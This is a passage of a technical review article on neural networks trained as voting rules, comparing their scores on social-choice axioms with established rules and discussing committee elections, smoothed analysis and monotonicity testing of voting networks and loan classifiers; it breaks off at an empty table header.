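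With two alternatives there are two copies. Suppose the network gives A a logit of 0.4 and B a logit of −0.1 on the original profile, so that only A wins. On the copy with the names exchanged, it gives A 0.3 and B 0.2, so both win, which violates neutrality. The alternative called B in the copy is the original A, so the averages are (0.4 + 0.2)/2 = 0.3 for A and (−0.1 + 0.3)/2 = 0.1 for B, and both win. If we start from the exchanged profile, we average the same four numbers, so both win there too.

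Five alternatives have 120 renamings, so each election takes 120 runs of the network, which requires little compute for networks this small. Doing the same for anonymity with 55 voters would take 55! runs, or about 10^73. The MLP and the convolutional network are not anonymous by construction, so Hornischer and Terzopoulou tried sampling 12 random renamings for them, with 10 random orders of the voters for each. That also makes 120 runs, but it guarantees neither neutrality nor anonymity. *A Canonicalization Perspective on Invariant and Equivariant Learning* (2024) describes losing the guarantee as a general drawback of sampling when there are too many permutations to average over.

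The same paper discusses canonicalization, a method that needs less computation and first puts every input into a standard form. One could sort the ballots alphabetically. All 10^73 orders of the same ballots give the same sorted list, so even an MLP would be anonymous after a single sort. Averaging over the 120 renamings, with the ballots sorted again each time, would make it neutral as well. The alternatives' names have no such standard form. If one voter ranks A over B and another ranks B over A, exchanging the names gives the same two ballots, so nothing in the profile determines which alternative should come first.

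The graph network of Li and colleagues stores each voter's score for a candidate on the edge between their two nodes. It applies the same functions at every node and combines messages from neighbours in a way that ignores their order, so it needs neither averaging nor sorting. They tested it on elections with 20 candidates, where averaging over renamings would take 20! runs, or about 2.4 × 10^18, instead of the single run their network needs.

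### Scores under impartial culture

Hornischer and Terzopoulou trained their networks for 15,000 steps on batches of 200 profiles with up to 55 voters and 5 alternatives. The word-embedding network trained in about two hours on a laptop, and the other two took five to six hours. The word-embedding network used only the Condorcet, Pareto and no-winner losses, while the other two also used losses for anonymity and independence. The table compares some of the results with established rules. Weak Nanson repeatedly removes all alternatives with below-average Borda scores.

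| Rule or network | Anonymity | Neutrality | Condorcet | Pareto | Independence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Voting | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 43.0 | 88.6 |
| Weak Nanson | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 40.0 | 88.0 |
| Borda | 100 | 100 | 95.5 | 100 | 37.2 | 86.5 |
| Copeland | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 28.0 | 85.6 |
| Plurality | 100 | 100 | 80.2 | 100 | 28.5 | 81.8 |
| Word-embedding, averaged over renamings | 100 | 100 | 96.8 | 100 | 41.2 | 87.6 |
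| Word-embedding, no averaging | 100 | 72.5 | 94.2 | 100 | 41.8 | 81.7 |
| MLP, averaged over renamings | 89.2 | 100 | 95.0 | 100 | 42.2 | 85.3 |
| MLP, sampled renamings and orders | 89.8 | 86.8 | 95.5 | 100 | 36.5 | 81.7 |
| MLP, no averaging | 77.8 | 75.8 | 92.5 | 100 | 39.5 | 77.1 |

The best network averages 87.6%, above Plurality, Borda and Copeland and about a point below Stable Voting. Without averaging over renamings, the same trained network satisfies neutrality on only 72.5% of profiles and averages 81.7%, level with Plurality. Neutrality accounts for 5.5 points of the 5.9-point difference. Penalties also have limits, since the MLP trained on the anonymity loss and still violated anonymity on more than a fifth of profiles.

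Hornischer and Terzopoulou conclude that networks fail to learn the axioms from examples but learn to vote with principles when trained on the axioms directly. The table supports this only in part. The best network's perfect anonymity and neutrality come from its design and from averaging, neither of which depends on the axiom losses. Averaging the outputs of a network trained on Copeland labels would make it neutral too. Hornischer and Terzopoulou did not do this in the earlier experiments because, they said, averaging doesn't match the loss used there and would make the axiom scores less clear. These results therefore don't show whether axiom losses work better than labels when both networks have the same guarantees.

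The independence column needs a different baseline from the others. With two alternatives, a ballot consists only of the voter's order of that pair, so no ballot can change while the order stays fixed, and independence cannot fail. If the number of alternatives is equally likely to be anything from one to five, about a quarter of the profiles that count toward the score have just two. Every rule therefore gets around 25 points automatically. Anti-Plurality, which elects the alternative with the fewest last places, has the lowest score of the 16 established rules, at 24.8%.

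### Is the learned rule better than Stable Voting?

Sampling error could explain both the one-point gap in the table and the smaller gap in the network's favour when the scores are averaged over five runs. The rows below include the other distributions. Each row is for a separate network, trained and tested on that distribution, with all scores averaged over five runs. Stable Voting always satisfies the Condorcet principle.

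| Distribution | Network's Condorcet score | Network's independence | Stable Voting's independence | Network's average | Stable Voting's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial culture | 96.8 | 45.9 | 40.5 | 88.5 | 88.1 |
| Mallows | 94.9 | 41.7 | 38.1 | 87.3 | 87.6 |
| Urn | 95.7 | 38.2 | 39.2 | 86.8 | 87.8 |
| Euclidean | 97.7 | 45.2 | 39.1 | 88.6 | 87.8 |

If each run drew fresh profiles, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.3 points. In that case, Stable Voting is clearly ahead under the urn model, the network is probably ahead under the Euclidean model, and the other two differences are too small to show which is ahead. In an earlier version of the article, the order under impartial culture was reversed, with Stable Voting averaging 88.0% over five runs and the network 87.9%. The network's lead over older rules is more certain, since it beats Borda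 by 0.9 to 2.5 points and Copeland by 1.4 to 3.0 points across all four distributions.

More training did not help. Hornischer and Terzopoulou kept training a word-embedding network in rounds of 20,000 steps, lowering the step size for the second and third rounds and adding the independence loss in the fourth.

| Round | Condorcet | Independence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.5 | 46.0 | 88.7 |
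| 2 | 100 | 38.5 | 87.7 |
| 3 | 100 | 34.8 | 87.0 |
| 4 | 100 | 31.8 | 86.3 |

The network got better at satisfying the Condorcet principle, which it was trained on, but worse on the average used to judge it. Its independence score fell by about four standard errors, which is unlikely to be noise. Arrow's theorem gives reason to expect such a conflict, but the conflict means the published score depends partly on when training stopped. The score also depends on the choice of losses. All seven combinations of the Condorcet, Pareto and independence losses were tried, and Condorcet with Pareto did best. Picking the best of several networks by a noisy score tends to overstate how good that network is.

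Li and colleagues mention that restricting the network's choice to the Smith set would give a perfect Condorcet score without training for it. The Smith set is the smallest set of alternatives whose members each beat everything outside it, so when there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only member. It is an open question whether independence would fall as it did here.

### How different the learned rule is

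On 10,000 random profiles under impartial culture, the network chose the same winning set as Black's rule 91.0% of the time. Black's rule elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise. The network matched Stable Voting on 90.5% of profiles, Borda on 89.5%, Weak Nanson on 88.4% and Copeland on 87.7%, so it disagrees with each of these rules on at least 9.0% of profiles. The smallest disagreement is 10.6% under the Mallows model, 11.1% under the urn model and 7.8% under the Euclidean model. Hornischer and Terzopoulou call the network's rule substantially different from existing ones.

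Borda and Copeland, two established rules, disagree more often than this, on 14.3% of profiles. Most of the disagreements between the network and Black's rule also concern ties. On 2.6% of profiles the network elects some but not all of Black's winners, and on 4.6% it elects all of them plus at least one more. On the remaining 1.8%, the network and Black's rule each elect an alternative that the other does not.

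To illustrate such a conflict, Hornischer and Terzopoulou searched the 10,000 profiles for the smallest electorate in which the network shares no winner with its five closest rules. They found this one, with eight voters:

| Voter | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, E, D, C |
| 2 | E, B, D, A, C |
| 3 | D, B, C, E, A |
| 4 | A, C, B, E, D |
| 5 | E, B, C, A, D |
| 6 | B, A, E, C, D |
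| 7 | E, A, C, D, B |
| 8 | A, B, D, E, C |

The network elects A. Plurality elects A and E, which have three first places each. Borda elects B, with 21 points to A's 20 and E's 19. B also wins under Copeland, because it beats C, D and E and ties with A, while A beats only C and D. Black's rule, Stable Voting and Weak Nanson also elect B.

Hornischer and Terzopoulou defend the network's choice by pointing out that three voters rank A first and two rank it second. But six voters rank B first or second, compared with five for A.

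The axioms do not determine who should win. There is no Condorcet winner, since B only ties with A, and the voters are not unanimous about any pair, so neither the Condorcet nor the Pareto principle applies. Independence does apply, but electing A alone and electing B alone both violate it. Suppose a rule elects A and not B. If we exchange the names A and B on every ballot, B must win by neutrality. Four voters had ranked A over B and four B over A, so these two groups can now trade ballots, and by anonymity B still wins. Every voter again orders A and B as they did at the start, but B has gone from losing to winning, which violates independence. The same argument shows that electing B alone violates it too. The argument applies to any anonymous and neutral rule whenever a winner and a loser split the voters evenly.

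### No right answer to compare with

A network trained on axioms has no target rule, such as Borda, to match, so its accuracy is undefined and a tester can judge it only by its axiom scores. A rule can have obvious faults and still score well. For example, suppose a rule elects the Condorcet winner if there is one, and otherwise elects the alternative with the lowest Borda score among those that aren't dominated. It is anonymous and neutral and satisfies the Condorcet and Pareto principles on every profile. With the 25 or so points it would get for independence by default, it would average about 85%, well above Plurality, even though it picks one of the least popular alternatives whenever the majorities form a cycle.

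One way to keep a target is to start with a known rule and then train on an axiom it violates. *DeepVoting* (Matone, Abramowitz and colleagues, 2024) does this for participation, the axiom that no voter can get a result they prefer by staying at home. Its networks take a profile as three square tables and output a probability for each candidate. The tables record who wins each head-to-head contest, by how many votes, and how many voters rank each candidate in each place. Reordering the voters doesn't change these counts, so the networks are anonymous by construction. The tables also stay the same size however many voters there are.

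Matone and colleagues first trained the networks to copy eight voting rules in elections with 44 voters and 11 candidates. They then trained them further with an added participation loss and tested them on 1,056 new profiles. For the network copying Copeland's rule, the participation loss fell from 0.222 to zero, while the average distance from Copeland's probabilities rose only from zero to 0.005. The result is promising, but no rule can satisfy both participation and the Condorcet principle on every profile when there are at least four candidates and 12 voters, so the network must still violate one of them on at least one profile. The published loss formula also penalises voters' gains from voting instead of their losses. This is probably a misprint, but it makes the scores harder to interpret.

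Their results show why a target is useful for catching failures that the axiom score misses. The network trained to copy Instant Runoff, which eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places until one has a majority, had a participation loss of zero before any training on the axiom. Its accuracy was 10.6%, barely better than guessing among 11 candidates. If a network's output hardly depends on the ballots, nobody can gain by withholding one.

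Anil and Bao instead trained networks for social welfare, the total benefit of the outcome to the voters, as did Li and colleagues. This gives a measure of success besides the axioms, but it requires knowing how much each voter values each candidate, which ranked ballots don't record.

In the master's thesis *Voting Theory and Machine Learning*, Pu (2025) used axiom losses to train a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. The learned rule satisfied independence unusually often. To find out how the rule worked, Pu fitted a decision tree to its choices. The tree indicated that, when electing a single winner, the rule depends mainly on the candidates near the top of the ballots. Pu attributes the high independence score to this, but Plurality uses only the top candidate on each ballot and has one of the lower independence scores in Hornischer and Terzopoulou's comparison.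 The decision tree is still useful because it describes the rule in terms that people can dispute.

### Equal weights are a choice

The averages in these comparisons weight all five axioms equally. All 16 established rules score 100% on anonymity, neutrality and Pareto, so their ranking depends only on their scores for the Condorcet principle and independence.

Over five runs under impartial culture, the network scores 5.4 points higher than Stable Voting on independence and 3.2 points lower on Condorcet, so the network is better if the two axioms count equally. Stable Voting is better if a point on Condorcet counts for more than 1.7 points on independence. Many people would weight them that way, because independence is the most disputed of the five axioms, and a Condorcet violation means that an alternative that a majority prefers to each of its rivals is not the sole winner.

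An average also lets a high score on one axiom make up for a very low score on another. Take a dictatorship, the rule "elect voter 1's favourite". It is neutral and satisfies the Pareto principle and independence on every profile. By a rough calculation for elections of this size, it would satisfy the Condorcet principle about 55% of the time and anonymity a little over 20%, mostly when there is only one alternative. Its average would be around 75%, within two or three points of the MLP without averaging, though few people would consider it close to a good voting rule.

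The same problem arises during training, when someone has to decide which losses to include and how to weight them. Caiata and colleagues also weight axioms equally when they look for the committee with the fewest violations. An and Du list two related open problems in the field: who should choose the axioms and their weights, and how others could contest the choice.

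## Committee elections and violation rates

A committee election fills k places instead of one. *Properties of Multiwinner Voting Rules* (2015) gives parliaments, product ranges, search results and job shortlists as examples. Caiata and colleagues trained networks to elect committees and scored them only on single-profile axioms. This avoids the missed violations that can inflate scores for anonymity and neutrality.

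### Four axioms that can conflict

Caiata and colleagues use 13 axioms, but most of the differences between rules come from a few of them. In the definitions below, n is the number of voters, and each voter counts as approving the k alternatives they rank highest.

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Condorcet committee | If there are k alternatives that each beat every other alternative outside the group by majority, they form the committee |
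| Solid coalitions | An alternative that at least n/k voters rank first is on the committee |
| Local stability | No outside alternative exists that at least n/k voters each prefer to every member |
| Justified representation | If at least n/k voters approve the same alternative, at least one of them approves a member |

Suppose nine voters elect three of five alternatives, so n/k is 3. Six voters rank A, B, C, D, E and three rank E, D, C, B, A. The Condorcet committee is A, B and C, since each of them beats D and E by 6 to 3. But three voters rank E first, so solid coalitions requires E to have a seat. The same three voters prefer E to all of A, B and C, so the committee violates local stability too. It does satisfy justified representation, because those three voters approve C. No committee can satisfy all four axioms here, because the Condorcet axiom excludes E and solid coalitions requires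 it.

### Labels from an exhaustive search

To make a training label, Caiata and colleagues sample a profile, rename its alternatives at random, try every possible committee and keep the one that violates the fewest axioms. With seven alternatives, there are at most 35 committees of any given size. Hornischer and Terzopoulou instead put the axioms in the loss function.

The label depends on which axioms are on the list. If only the four axioms above count, electing A, B and E in the nine-voter example causes one violation, and electing A, B and C causes two. On the full list, A, B and C is the better committee, with three violations compared with four for A, B and E. The additional axioms that electing E violates include one against electing any candidate whom a majority ranks last.

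Several committees can tie for the fewest violations. Under the four axioms, the committee {A, C, E} does as well as {A, B, E}, and the search picks {A, B, E} because it comes first alphabetically. A network that elected {A, C, E} would be scored as inaccurate even though it broke no more axioms than the label does. Alphabetical tie-breaking also keeps the labels from being neutral, even though random renaming stops the profiles from favouring particular names.

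At this size the search is a usable voting rule, and by definition no network can have a lower average violation rate. A network would be more useful in elections too large to search, but the search couldn't supply labels for those elections. Caiata and colleagues stop at seven alternatives because some of their axioms take a long time to check, and they leave larger elections to future work.

### What the input leaves out

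Like Matone and colleagues' networks, this one takes a profile as three square tables, which contain 147 numbers in total when there are seven alternatives. The tables record head-to-head winners, head-to-head votes, and how many voters rank each alternative in each place. They don't record who cast which ballot, so the network is anonymous by construction. It outputs one value per alternative, and the k alternatives with the highest values form the committee.

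The tables don't record whole ballots, which some axioms depend on. Suppose 50 voters elect two of four alternatives. In one profile, 25 voters rank A, B, C, D and 25 rank D, C, B, A. In another, 25 rank D, B, C, A and 25 rank A, C, B, D. All three tables are identical for the two profiles, because every head-to-head contest is a 25–25 tie and each alternative occupies the same places equally often. Electing A and C satisfies justified representation in the first profile but not in the second, where 25 voters approve D and B and neither is elected. Electing A and D satisfies it in both, so the axiom can still be met here without the missing information, but a network with this input cannot distinguish the two profiles.

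Caiata and colleagues ran the experiment with 50 voters, 5 to 7 alternatives, every committee size and 17 ways of generating profiles, one of which mixes the other 16. For each of the 255 resulting settings, they trained separate networks on 25,000 profiles and tested them on another 25,000.

### Results with seven alternatives

The table shows violation rates averaged over all committee sizes and distributions. An entry of 0 means there were no violations, while 0.000 means the rate was rounded to zero. Borda elects the k alternatives with the highest Borda scores, and Bloc elects the k with the most approvals. The Single Transferable Vote (STV) elects alternatives that reach a quota of first places, transfers their surplus votes, and eliminates the weakest alternatives. Chamberlin–Courant maximises the number of voters who approve at least one member.

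| Rule | All 13 axioms | Condorcet committee | Solid coalitions | Local stability | Justified representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest possible violations | 0.009 | 0.036 | 0.005 | 0.059 | 0 |
| Network, all axioms | 0.017 | 0.015 | 0.046 | 0.092 | 0.001 |
| Borda | 0.021 | 0.125 | 0.031 | 0.056 | 0.000 |
| Network, six strongest axioms | 0.038 | 0.200 | 0.044 | 0.082 | 0.000 |
| Bloc | 0.039 | 0.254 | 0.061 | 0.106 | 0.000 |
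| STV | 0.048 | 0.442 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| Chamberlin–Courant | 0.195 | 0.756 | 0.232 | 0.301 | 0 |
| Random committees | 0.237 | 0.845 | 0.252 | 0.419 | 0.049 |

The network trained on all axioms has a lower average violation rate than any of the 14 established rules in the comparison. It closes 96% of the gap between random committees and the best possible ones, compared with 95% for Borda, which needs no training.

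The network's lead over Borda comes entirely from the Condorcet axiom. On the other 12 axioms, Borda's average violation rate is about 0.013 and the network's is 0.017. Borda is also ahead on those 12 with five and six alternatives. The network's overall advantage shrinks as the number of alternatives grows. Its average rate is half of Borda's with five alternatives (0.006 against 0.012), two thirds with six (0.011 against 0.016) and four fifths with seven.

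The network violates the axioms that protect minorities more often than STV does. STV never violates solid coalitions and almost never violates local stability, so a locally stable committee must exist on at least 99.9% of these profiles, but the network fails to elect one on 9.2%. This is partly because of its labels, since the exhaustive search that produced them violates local stability on 5.9% of profiles in order to satisfy other axioms. STV would be better for someone who cares most about minorities, though it violates the Condorcet axiom on 44% of profiles.

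The network violates the Condorcet axiom less often than its training labels do (0.015 against 0.036). The search sometimes rejects the Condorcet committee to satisfy a group of voters, as the four-axiom search did for the supporters of E. The network probably fails to learn many of these exceptions and elects the Condorcet committee anyway, which would also explain why it violates solid coalitions nine times as often as the labels do. Missing information can't explain the higher rate for solid coalitions, because that axiom depends only on first places, which the input includes.

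Borda's strong showing led Caiata and colleagues to search for better lists of points. For committees of three, they found a list that gives 1, 0.77, 0.71, 0.24, 0.16, 0.08 and 0 points for first to last place. On the mixture of distributions, such lists have an average violation rate of 0.019 over the six committee sizes, compared with 0.022 for Borda. The gain is small, but people can dispute seven published numbers much more easily than a network with five hidden layers. Like Borda, these rules are also anonymous and monotone.

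### Why the strongest axioms were not enough

Caiata and colleagues identify six of the 13 axioms that together imply the other seven: the Condorcet committee axiom, local stability, a strong form of the Pareto principle, the ban on seating anyone whom a majority ranks last, and two axioms about fair shares for groups. One might therefore expect training on these six alone to work as well as training on all 13.

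Training on only six axioms worked much worse, with an average violation rate of 0.038 across all axioms instead of 0.017. Even on those six, the network averaged 0.069, while the one trained on all 13 averaged 0.028. The averages cover different distributions, because Caiata and colleagues trained the six-axiom network on only nine of the 17, but this can't explain the whole gap. If the 13-axiom network had made all its violations on those nine distributions, its averages there would still be lower, at about 0.032 for all axioms and 0.053 for the six.

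Caiata and colleagues think the simpler axioms give the network extra information about the harder ones. The implications between axioms are useful only when a committee satisfies the strong axioms, and often no committee does. The full list of axioms can separate two committees that the short list may count as equal. For example, both may violate the Condorcet axiom while only one includes the alternative that a majority ranks first. Using fewer axioms probably also produces more ties, and so more labels that depend on alphabetical order.

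### How the rates change with the profiles

Even similar-sounding distributions can give very different violation rates. In a single-peaked profile, the alternatives lie on a line and voters prefer those closer to their favourite. Caiata and colleagues generate such profiles by two standard methods, named after Vincent Conitzer and Toby Walsh. Many rules often violate local stability on profiles from Conitzer's method, but not on those from Walsh's.

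The likely reason is that Conitzer's method spreads voters' favourites evenly along the line, while Walsh's makes every single-peaked ranking equally likely, which puts most favourites near the middle. For example, if the seven alternatives are numbered along the line and 50 voters elect 2, 3, 4 and 5, the committee violates local stability when at least 13 voters prefer the same unelected alternative to every committee member. Every voter whose favourite is 6 or 7 prefers 6 to the whole committee. On average, there are about 14 such voters under Conitzer's method, but only five or six under Walsh's.

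Some high rates are due to tie-breaking. If all voters have the same ranking, every committee that includes one of their approved alternatives is equally good under Chamberlin–Courant, and alphabetical order breaks the tie. Breaking ties instead by the number of voters with two approved committee members, then three, and so on, lowers the average violation rate over all distributions from 0.195 to 0.061.

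The networks did worse on real elections. Caiata and colleagues took networks trained on the mixture of distributions and applied them to all the complete profiles with 5 to 7 alternatives in PrefLib, the library of human preference data, which had only 56 of them.

| Rule | 5 alternatives (15 profiles) | 6 alternatives (19 profiles) | 7 alternatives (22 profiles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest possible violations | 0.004 | 0.007 | 0.010 |
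| STV | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.027 |
| Borda | 0.015 | 0.023 | 0.030 |
| One random voter's top k | 0.104 | 0.110 | 0.091 |
| Network, all axioms | 0.081 | 0.117 | 0.102 |
| Random committees | 0.255 | 0.192 | 0.303 |

Caiata and colleagues conclude that the network "generalizes well", citing its lead over random committees, but those are a weak baseline. With seven alternatives, 11 of the 14 established rules do better than the network, including the rule that lets one randomly chosen voter pick the entire committee. The sample is small, but the network's violation rate is more than three times Borda's in all three columns. More real data exist for larger elections. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025), which studies methods for choosing a voting rule, measures the same violation rate on 1,392 PrefLib elections with 5 to 20 alternatives.

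### Average case or worst case

Traditional voting theory judges a rule by its worst case, so one bad profile is enough for a rule to fail an axiom. Caiata and colleagues argue for judging by the average case instead, because a rule that can violate an axiom may hardly ever do so. Armstrong (2025) makes the same case in a doctoral thesis, *The Power of Experimental Approaches to Social Choice*, arguing that a worst-case proof may give no information about a rule's typical behaviour. An and Du add that universal guarantees can be too pessimistic and rule out methods that work well on realistic data.

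The results partly support this argument. Chamberlin–Courant is guaranteed to satisfy justified representation and Borda is not, yet Borda violates it on fewer than one profile in 2,000. Across all 13 axioms, Chamberlin–Courant does only slightly better than choosing at random. On some profiles, every committee violates at least one axiom, so a standard that required a rule to satisfy the whole list on every profile would reject every possible rule.

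A low violation rate may only reflect easy profiles. Random committees violate justified representation on 4.9% of the test profiles, so a rate near zero is weak evidence that a rule is good. Boehmer, Glessen and Peters (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Proportionality in Approval-Based Multiwinner Elections*, looked at real votes on how to spend city budgets, treating each as an election for a committee of half the projects. Most committees satisfied the axiom in many of these elections, but at most a quarter did in 24 of the 360. For a stronger axiom, which gives larger groups a claim to more members, at most 5% of committees passed in 56 of the 360. The share of committees that pass can also jump when the committee grows by a single seat. A rule could therefore have a low average violation rate and still fail in most of the elections where the axiom rules out many committees.

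An average over profiles is also a poor guide to how the network treats any one electorate. The network violates solid coalitions on 4.6% of profiles. If a town's voters divide in much the same way at every election, and the network fails on that profile, the same group could lose its seat every time. The violation rate would be the same if the failures were spread evenly across all towns.

A low average violation rate also doesn't protect against people who deliberately search for violations. Suppose a network violates an axiom on one random profile in 10,000. Anyone with a copy of the network could expect to find such a profile after about 10,000 random tries, which takes a computer little time. Making that profile occur in a real election is harder because a few conspirators control only their own ballots, but in a close election those may be enough. An and Du list robustness to strategic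 coalitions and to changing electorates among the open problems for learned rules.

Smoothed analysis, borrowed from the study of algorithms, is a compromise between the two standards. *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice* (2020) motivates it by the complaint that average-case results depend on a distribution that may be unrealistic. *The Smoothed Satisfaction of Voting Axioms* (2021) defines the score for a rule r, an axiom X and n voters as

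min over π_1, …, π_n in Π of Pr( r satisfies X on P )

An adversary picks a distribution π_i for each voter from an allowed set Π, and the ballots that make up the profile P are then drawn at random from these distributions. The score is the lowest probability of satisfaction that the adversary can force (strictly an infimum, since there may be no minimum). If Π contains only the uniform distribution, this is the average case under impartial culture. With a larger set, the adversary can produce close elections by making half the voters lean towards A and half towards B, but can't choose the exact ballots. *Smoothed Analysis of Social Choice, Revisited* (2022), which instead adds a little random noise to the votes in a worst-case profile, finds that the approach helps in some cases and not in others.

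One can sometimes prove the smoothed score of a written rule. With a trained network, a tester would have to search for the worst distributions, and each one tried gives only an upper limit on the score. Reporting the result on the worst of the 17 distributions next to the average over all of them would be a crude but easy start.

For single-profile axioms, one can also check the actual result before announcing it. Boehmer and colleagues note that for justified representation and their stronger axiom, a computer can check a committee quickly, and a committee that passes always exists. In *Learning Proportional Committees from Violation Feedback* (2026), a learner proposes a committee, is shown a group of voters whose claim the committee violates, and tries again until a committee satisfies the axiom. Such a check can prevent committees that violate these axioms from being announced, however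 often a network produces them. It can't detect violations of cross-profile axioms such as anonymity and monotonicity.

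## Monotonicity in voting networks and loan classifiers

To test a voting network for monotonicity, one moves the winner up on some ballots, runs the network again and checks that the same alternative still wins. To run the same test on a loan classifier, one raises an applicant's income, leaves everything else unchanged and checks that an approval doesn't become a refusal. Researchers have tested classifiers for loans and similar decisions far more often than voting networks.

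### Raising the winner

*Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* proposes a method that chooses a voting rule for each profile, and tests whether the method is monotonic. The method repeatedly splits the voters into two random groups, ranks the alternatives in each group under every candidate rule, and keeps the rule whose two rankings agree best. The researchers took the alternative that came first, moved it up in the rankings of a random share of the voters between 20% and 80%, and ran the method again. They counted a violation if the alternative no longer came first. With 100 voters and at least ten alternatives, this happened less than 5% of the time, except under impartial culture.

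All five candidate rules in this test, including Plurality and Borda, are monotone, so the violations come from switching between them. In one example from the paper's proofs, some voters move an alternative up one place and it drops from a tie for first to a tie for last. The extra support has changed the chosen rule from Veto, which ranks alternatives by how few voters put them last, to Plurality. A trained model can fail in the same way if it applies one sensible formula to one kind of input and a different one to a neighbouring kind.

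A test that changes a fifth or more of the ballots at once can easily miss a monotonicity violation that a smaller change would reveal. In the earlier example of Plurality with Runoff, A loses the election when two of the 17 voters move A to first place. If a third voter had done the same, A would have won with nine first places, an outright majority.

Small changes are also easier to check completely. Any raise is a series of single steps in which one voter swaps the winner with the alternative directly above it. A rule that violates monotonicity must therefore violate it at a single step on some profile. An election with 55 voters allows at most 55 such steps from a given profile, so a tester can try them all with at most 55 extra runs of the network.

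None of the voting studies described so far has published such a count for a trained network.

### A penalty for slopes in the wrong direction

Li and colleagues come closest. Their graph network is anonymous and neutral by construction, but its design does not make it monotone, so they offer a penalty that developers can add during training:

L_mono = Σ_i Σ_j max( −∂p_j/∂s_ij , 0 )

Here s_ij is voter i's score for candidate j, and p_j is candidate j's probability of winning. A voter-candidate pair adds to the penalty only if slightly raising the score lowers p_j, so a pair where p_j falls at a rate of 0.2 per unit of score adds 0.2. Training on this penalty requires differentiating the network twice, which takes a lot of computation, so Li and colleagues compute it for only a sample of candidates in each batch.

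They first trained networks to pick the candidate who maximises one of three measures of the voters' welfare. All three measures are monotone, and the penalty fell to zero even in networks that weren't trained on it. They also tried a harder case, the Single Transferable Vote, which is not monotone. Training with the penalty lowered its measured value without hurting accuracy, and Li and colleagues conclude that the network had found a monotone approximation of the rule. But their networks matched this rule in only about half of the elections in the main experiment, so a network could easily have become monotone without becoming less accurate.

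Li and colleagues report the penalty and the accuracy, but not how often a winner loses after gaining support. This can happen even when the penalty is zero. Suppose A, B and C have winning probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and a voter raises A's score. If the probabilities become 0.42, 0.50 and 0.08, the penalty is zero because A's probability has gone up. But B now has the highest probability, so choosing the most probable candidate would elect B instead of A.

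Ranked ballots add another gap. To apply the network to rankings, Li and colleagues turn each place into a score, so with five candidates, moving A up one place adds 0.2 to A's score and takes 0.2 from the candidate A overtakes. The penalty depends only on how A's own score affects p_A. If p_A rises by 0.1 per unit of A's score but by 0.3 per unit of the other candidate's, the swap changes p_A by roughly 0.02 − 0.06 = −0.04. Moving up the ballot then makes A less likely to win, again with no penalty. Counting how often a winning candidate loses after moving up one place would show how much either gap matters in practice.

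### Searching a loan model for a bad pair

Testers of a loan model often can't see its gradients and can only submit applications and read the outputs. *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models* (Sharma and Wehrheim, 2020) presents an early method for this case. The method builds a simple imitation of the model, uses logical reasoning to find a monotonicity violation in the imitation, and then checks whether the real model has the same violation.

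They illustrate the search with two features, income in thousands of dollars and the length of the applicant's current contract. Five past applicants serve as training data, and a decision tree fitted to them gives these loan grades:

| | Income below 30 | Income from 30 to under 50 | Income 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract shorter than 10 | no loan | high | high |
| Contract of 10 or more | medium | medium | high |

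The tree classifies all five applicants correctly. It is also monotone in income, since the grade never falls from left to right. But in the middle column, a longer contract lowers the grade from high to medium, when it should count in the applicant's favour. Each row is reasonable by itself, and the fault is visible only when the two rows are compared.

The full method works in a loop:

1. Send the model a batch of inputs, mostly random, and record its answers.
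2. Fit a decision tree to those answers.
3. Write the tree as logical formulas for two applicants at once, and ask a solver for a pair in which the second has a longer contract, the same income and a lower grade.
4. Submit the pair to the real model. If the model also gives the second applicant the lower grade, stop and report the violation.
5. Otherwise, add the model's answers to the data, fit a new tree and go back to step 3.

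For the tree above, the solver returns two applicants with an income of 30 and contracts of 9 and 10, which the tree grades high and medium. Suppose the bank's real model grades both medium, so the pair is a false alarm caused by the tree's inaccuracy. After refitting, the tree might require an income of 35 for a high grade on a short contract, and the solver would return an income of 35 with the same two contracts. If the bank's model grades these applicants high and medium, the tester has found a real violation.

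Refitting the tree after every false alarm would be slow, so Sharma and Wehrheim collect many pairs from each tree. They forbid the solver to reuse a value it has already returned, and they force it down other branches. The search ends after about 1,000 pairs, or earlier if the solver proves that the tree has no violation. Such a proof gives little information about the real model.

They tried the method on 90 models, made by applying nine learning algorithms to ten public datasets. One of the algorithms, run with monotonicity constraints switched on, was LightGBM, which builds "boosted" trees, where each new tree corrects the errors of those before it. They compared the method with two kinds of random testing. Adaptive random testing spreads its test pairs as widely as possible over the input space, and property-based testing uses an off-the-shelf tool that generates inputs to check a stated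 property. For each algorithm, the table shows how many of the ten models had a violation that each method found.

| Algorithm | Property-based | Adaptive random | Solver-guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Random forest | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| Support vector machine | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| Logistic regression | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Gradient boosting | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| AdaBoost | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| Neural network | 4 | 6 | 8 |
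| Naive Bayes | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| LightGBM, constrained | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| All 90 models | 42 | 58 | 68 |

The guided search was also faster on every model. But random testing found violations in nine models where the guided search found none. All nine came from two datasets on which the models were inaccurate, and Sharma and Wehrheim suggest that the trees imitated those models poorly. Including these nine, 77 models had a confirmed violation, among them 75 of the 80 trained without constraints.

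That total counts a model that violates monotonicity on one pair of inputs the same as a model that violates it for every applicant. Two-class logistic regression can do the latter. It adds up weighted features, so it can violate monotonicity in a feature only if that feature's weight has the wrong sign, and then raising the feature moves every applicant's score the wrong way. Some of the violations may also be the tester's mistake. On census data, Sharma and Wehrheim required that predicted income never fall with age, but real incomes sometimes do.

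### How often accurate models go the wrong way

*Monotonicity Under Federated Aggregation* measures how often violations occur in small neural networks trained on six tasks, including predicting credit ratings, incomes, heart disease and reoffending (the COMPAS data). At each of many inputs, the study computes the slope of the network's output in every feature that has a required direction, and counts the input as a violation if any slope is wrong by more than a tiny tolerance. The table gives averages over five or ten training runs. The last column counts only slopes that are wrong by at least 0.1 on the logit scale for a typical change in the feature.

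| Task | Rules | Violations among test cases | Violations over the whole input range | Clear violations over the whole range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
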